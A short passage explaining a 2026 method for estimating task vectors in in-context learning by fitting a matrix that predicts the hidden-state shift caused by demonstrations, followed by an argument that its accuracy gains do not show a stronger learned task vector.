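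Kwon, Choi and Sohn (2026), in *Distributional Alignment as a Criterion for Designing Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, instead estimate what the demonstrations do to the final hidden state. They run a set of unlabelled queries with and without demonstrations and fit a matrix $A$ that predicts the difference:

$$h_{\text{with}}(x) - h_{\text{without}}(x) \approx A\, h_{\text{without}}(x)$$

For a new query, the method adds the predicted difference to the hidden state from a run without demonstrations. This improved average accuracy by 9.2% over earlier task-vector methods on eight classification benchmarks and five language models.

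The added vector differs from query to query, so it isn't a fixed summary of the task. The method also adds it after the last layer, when the model only has to convert the hidden state into probabilities. The method can therefore imitate the effect of demonstrations without the model's layers carrying out the task, so its high accuracy is not evidence that training gave the model a stronger task vector.
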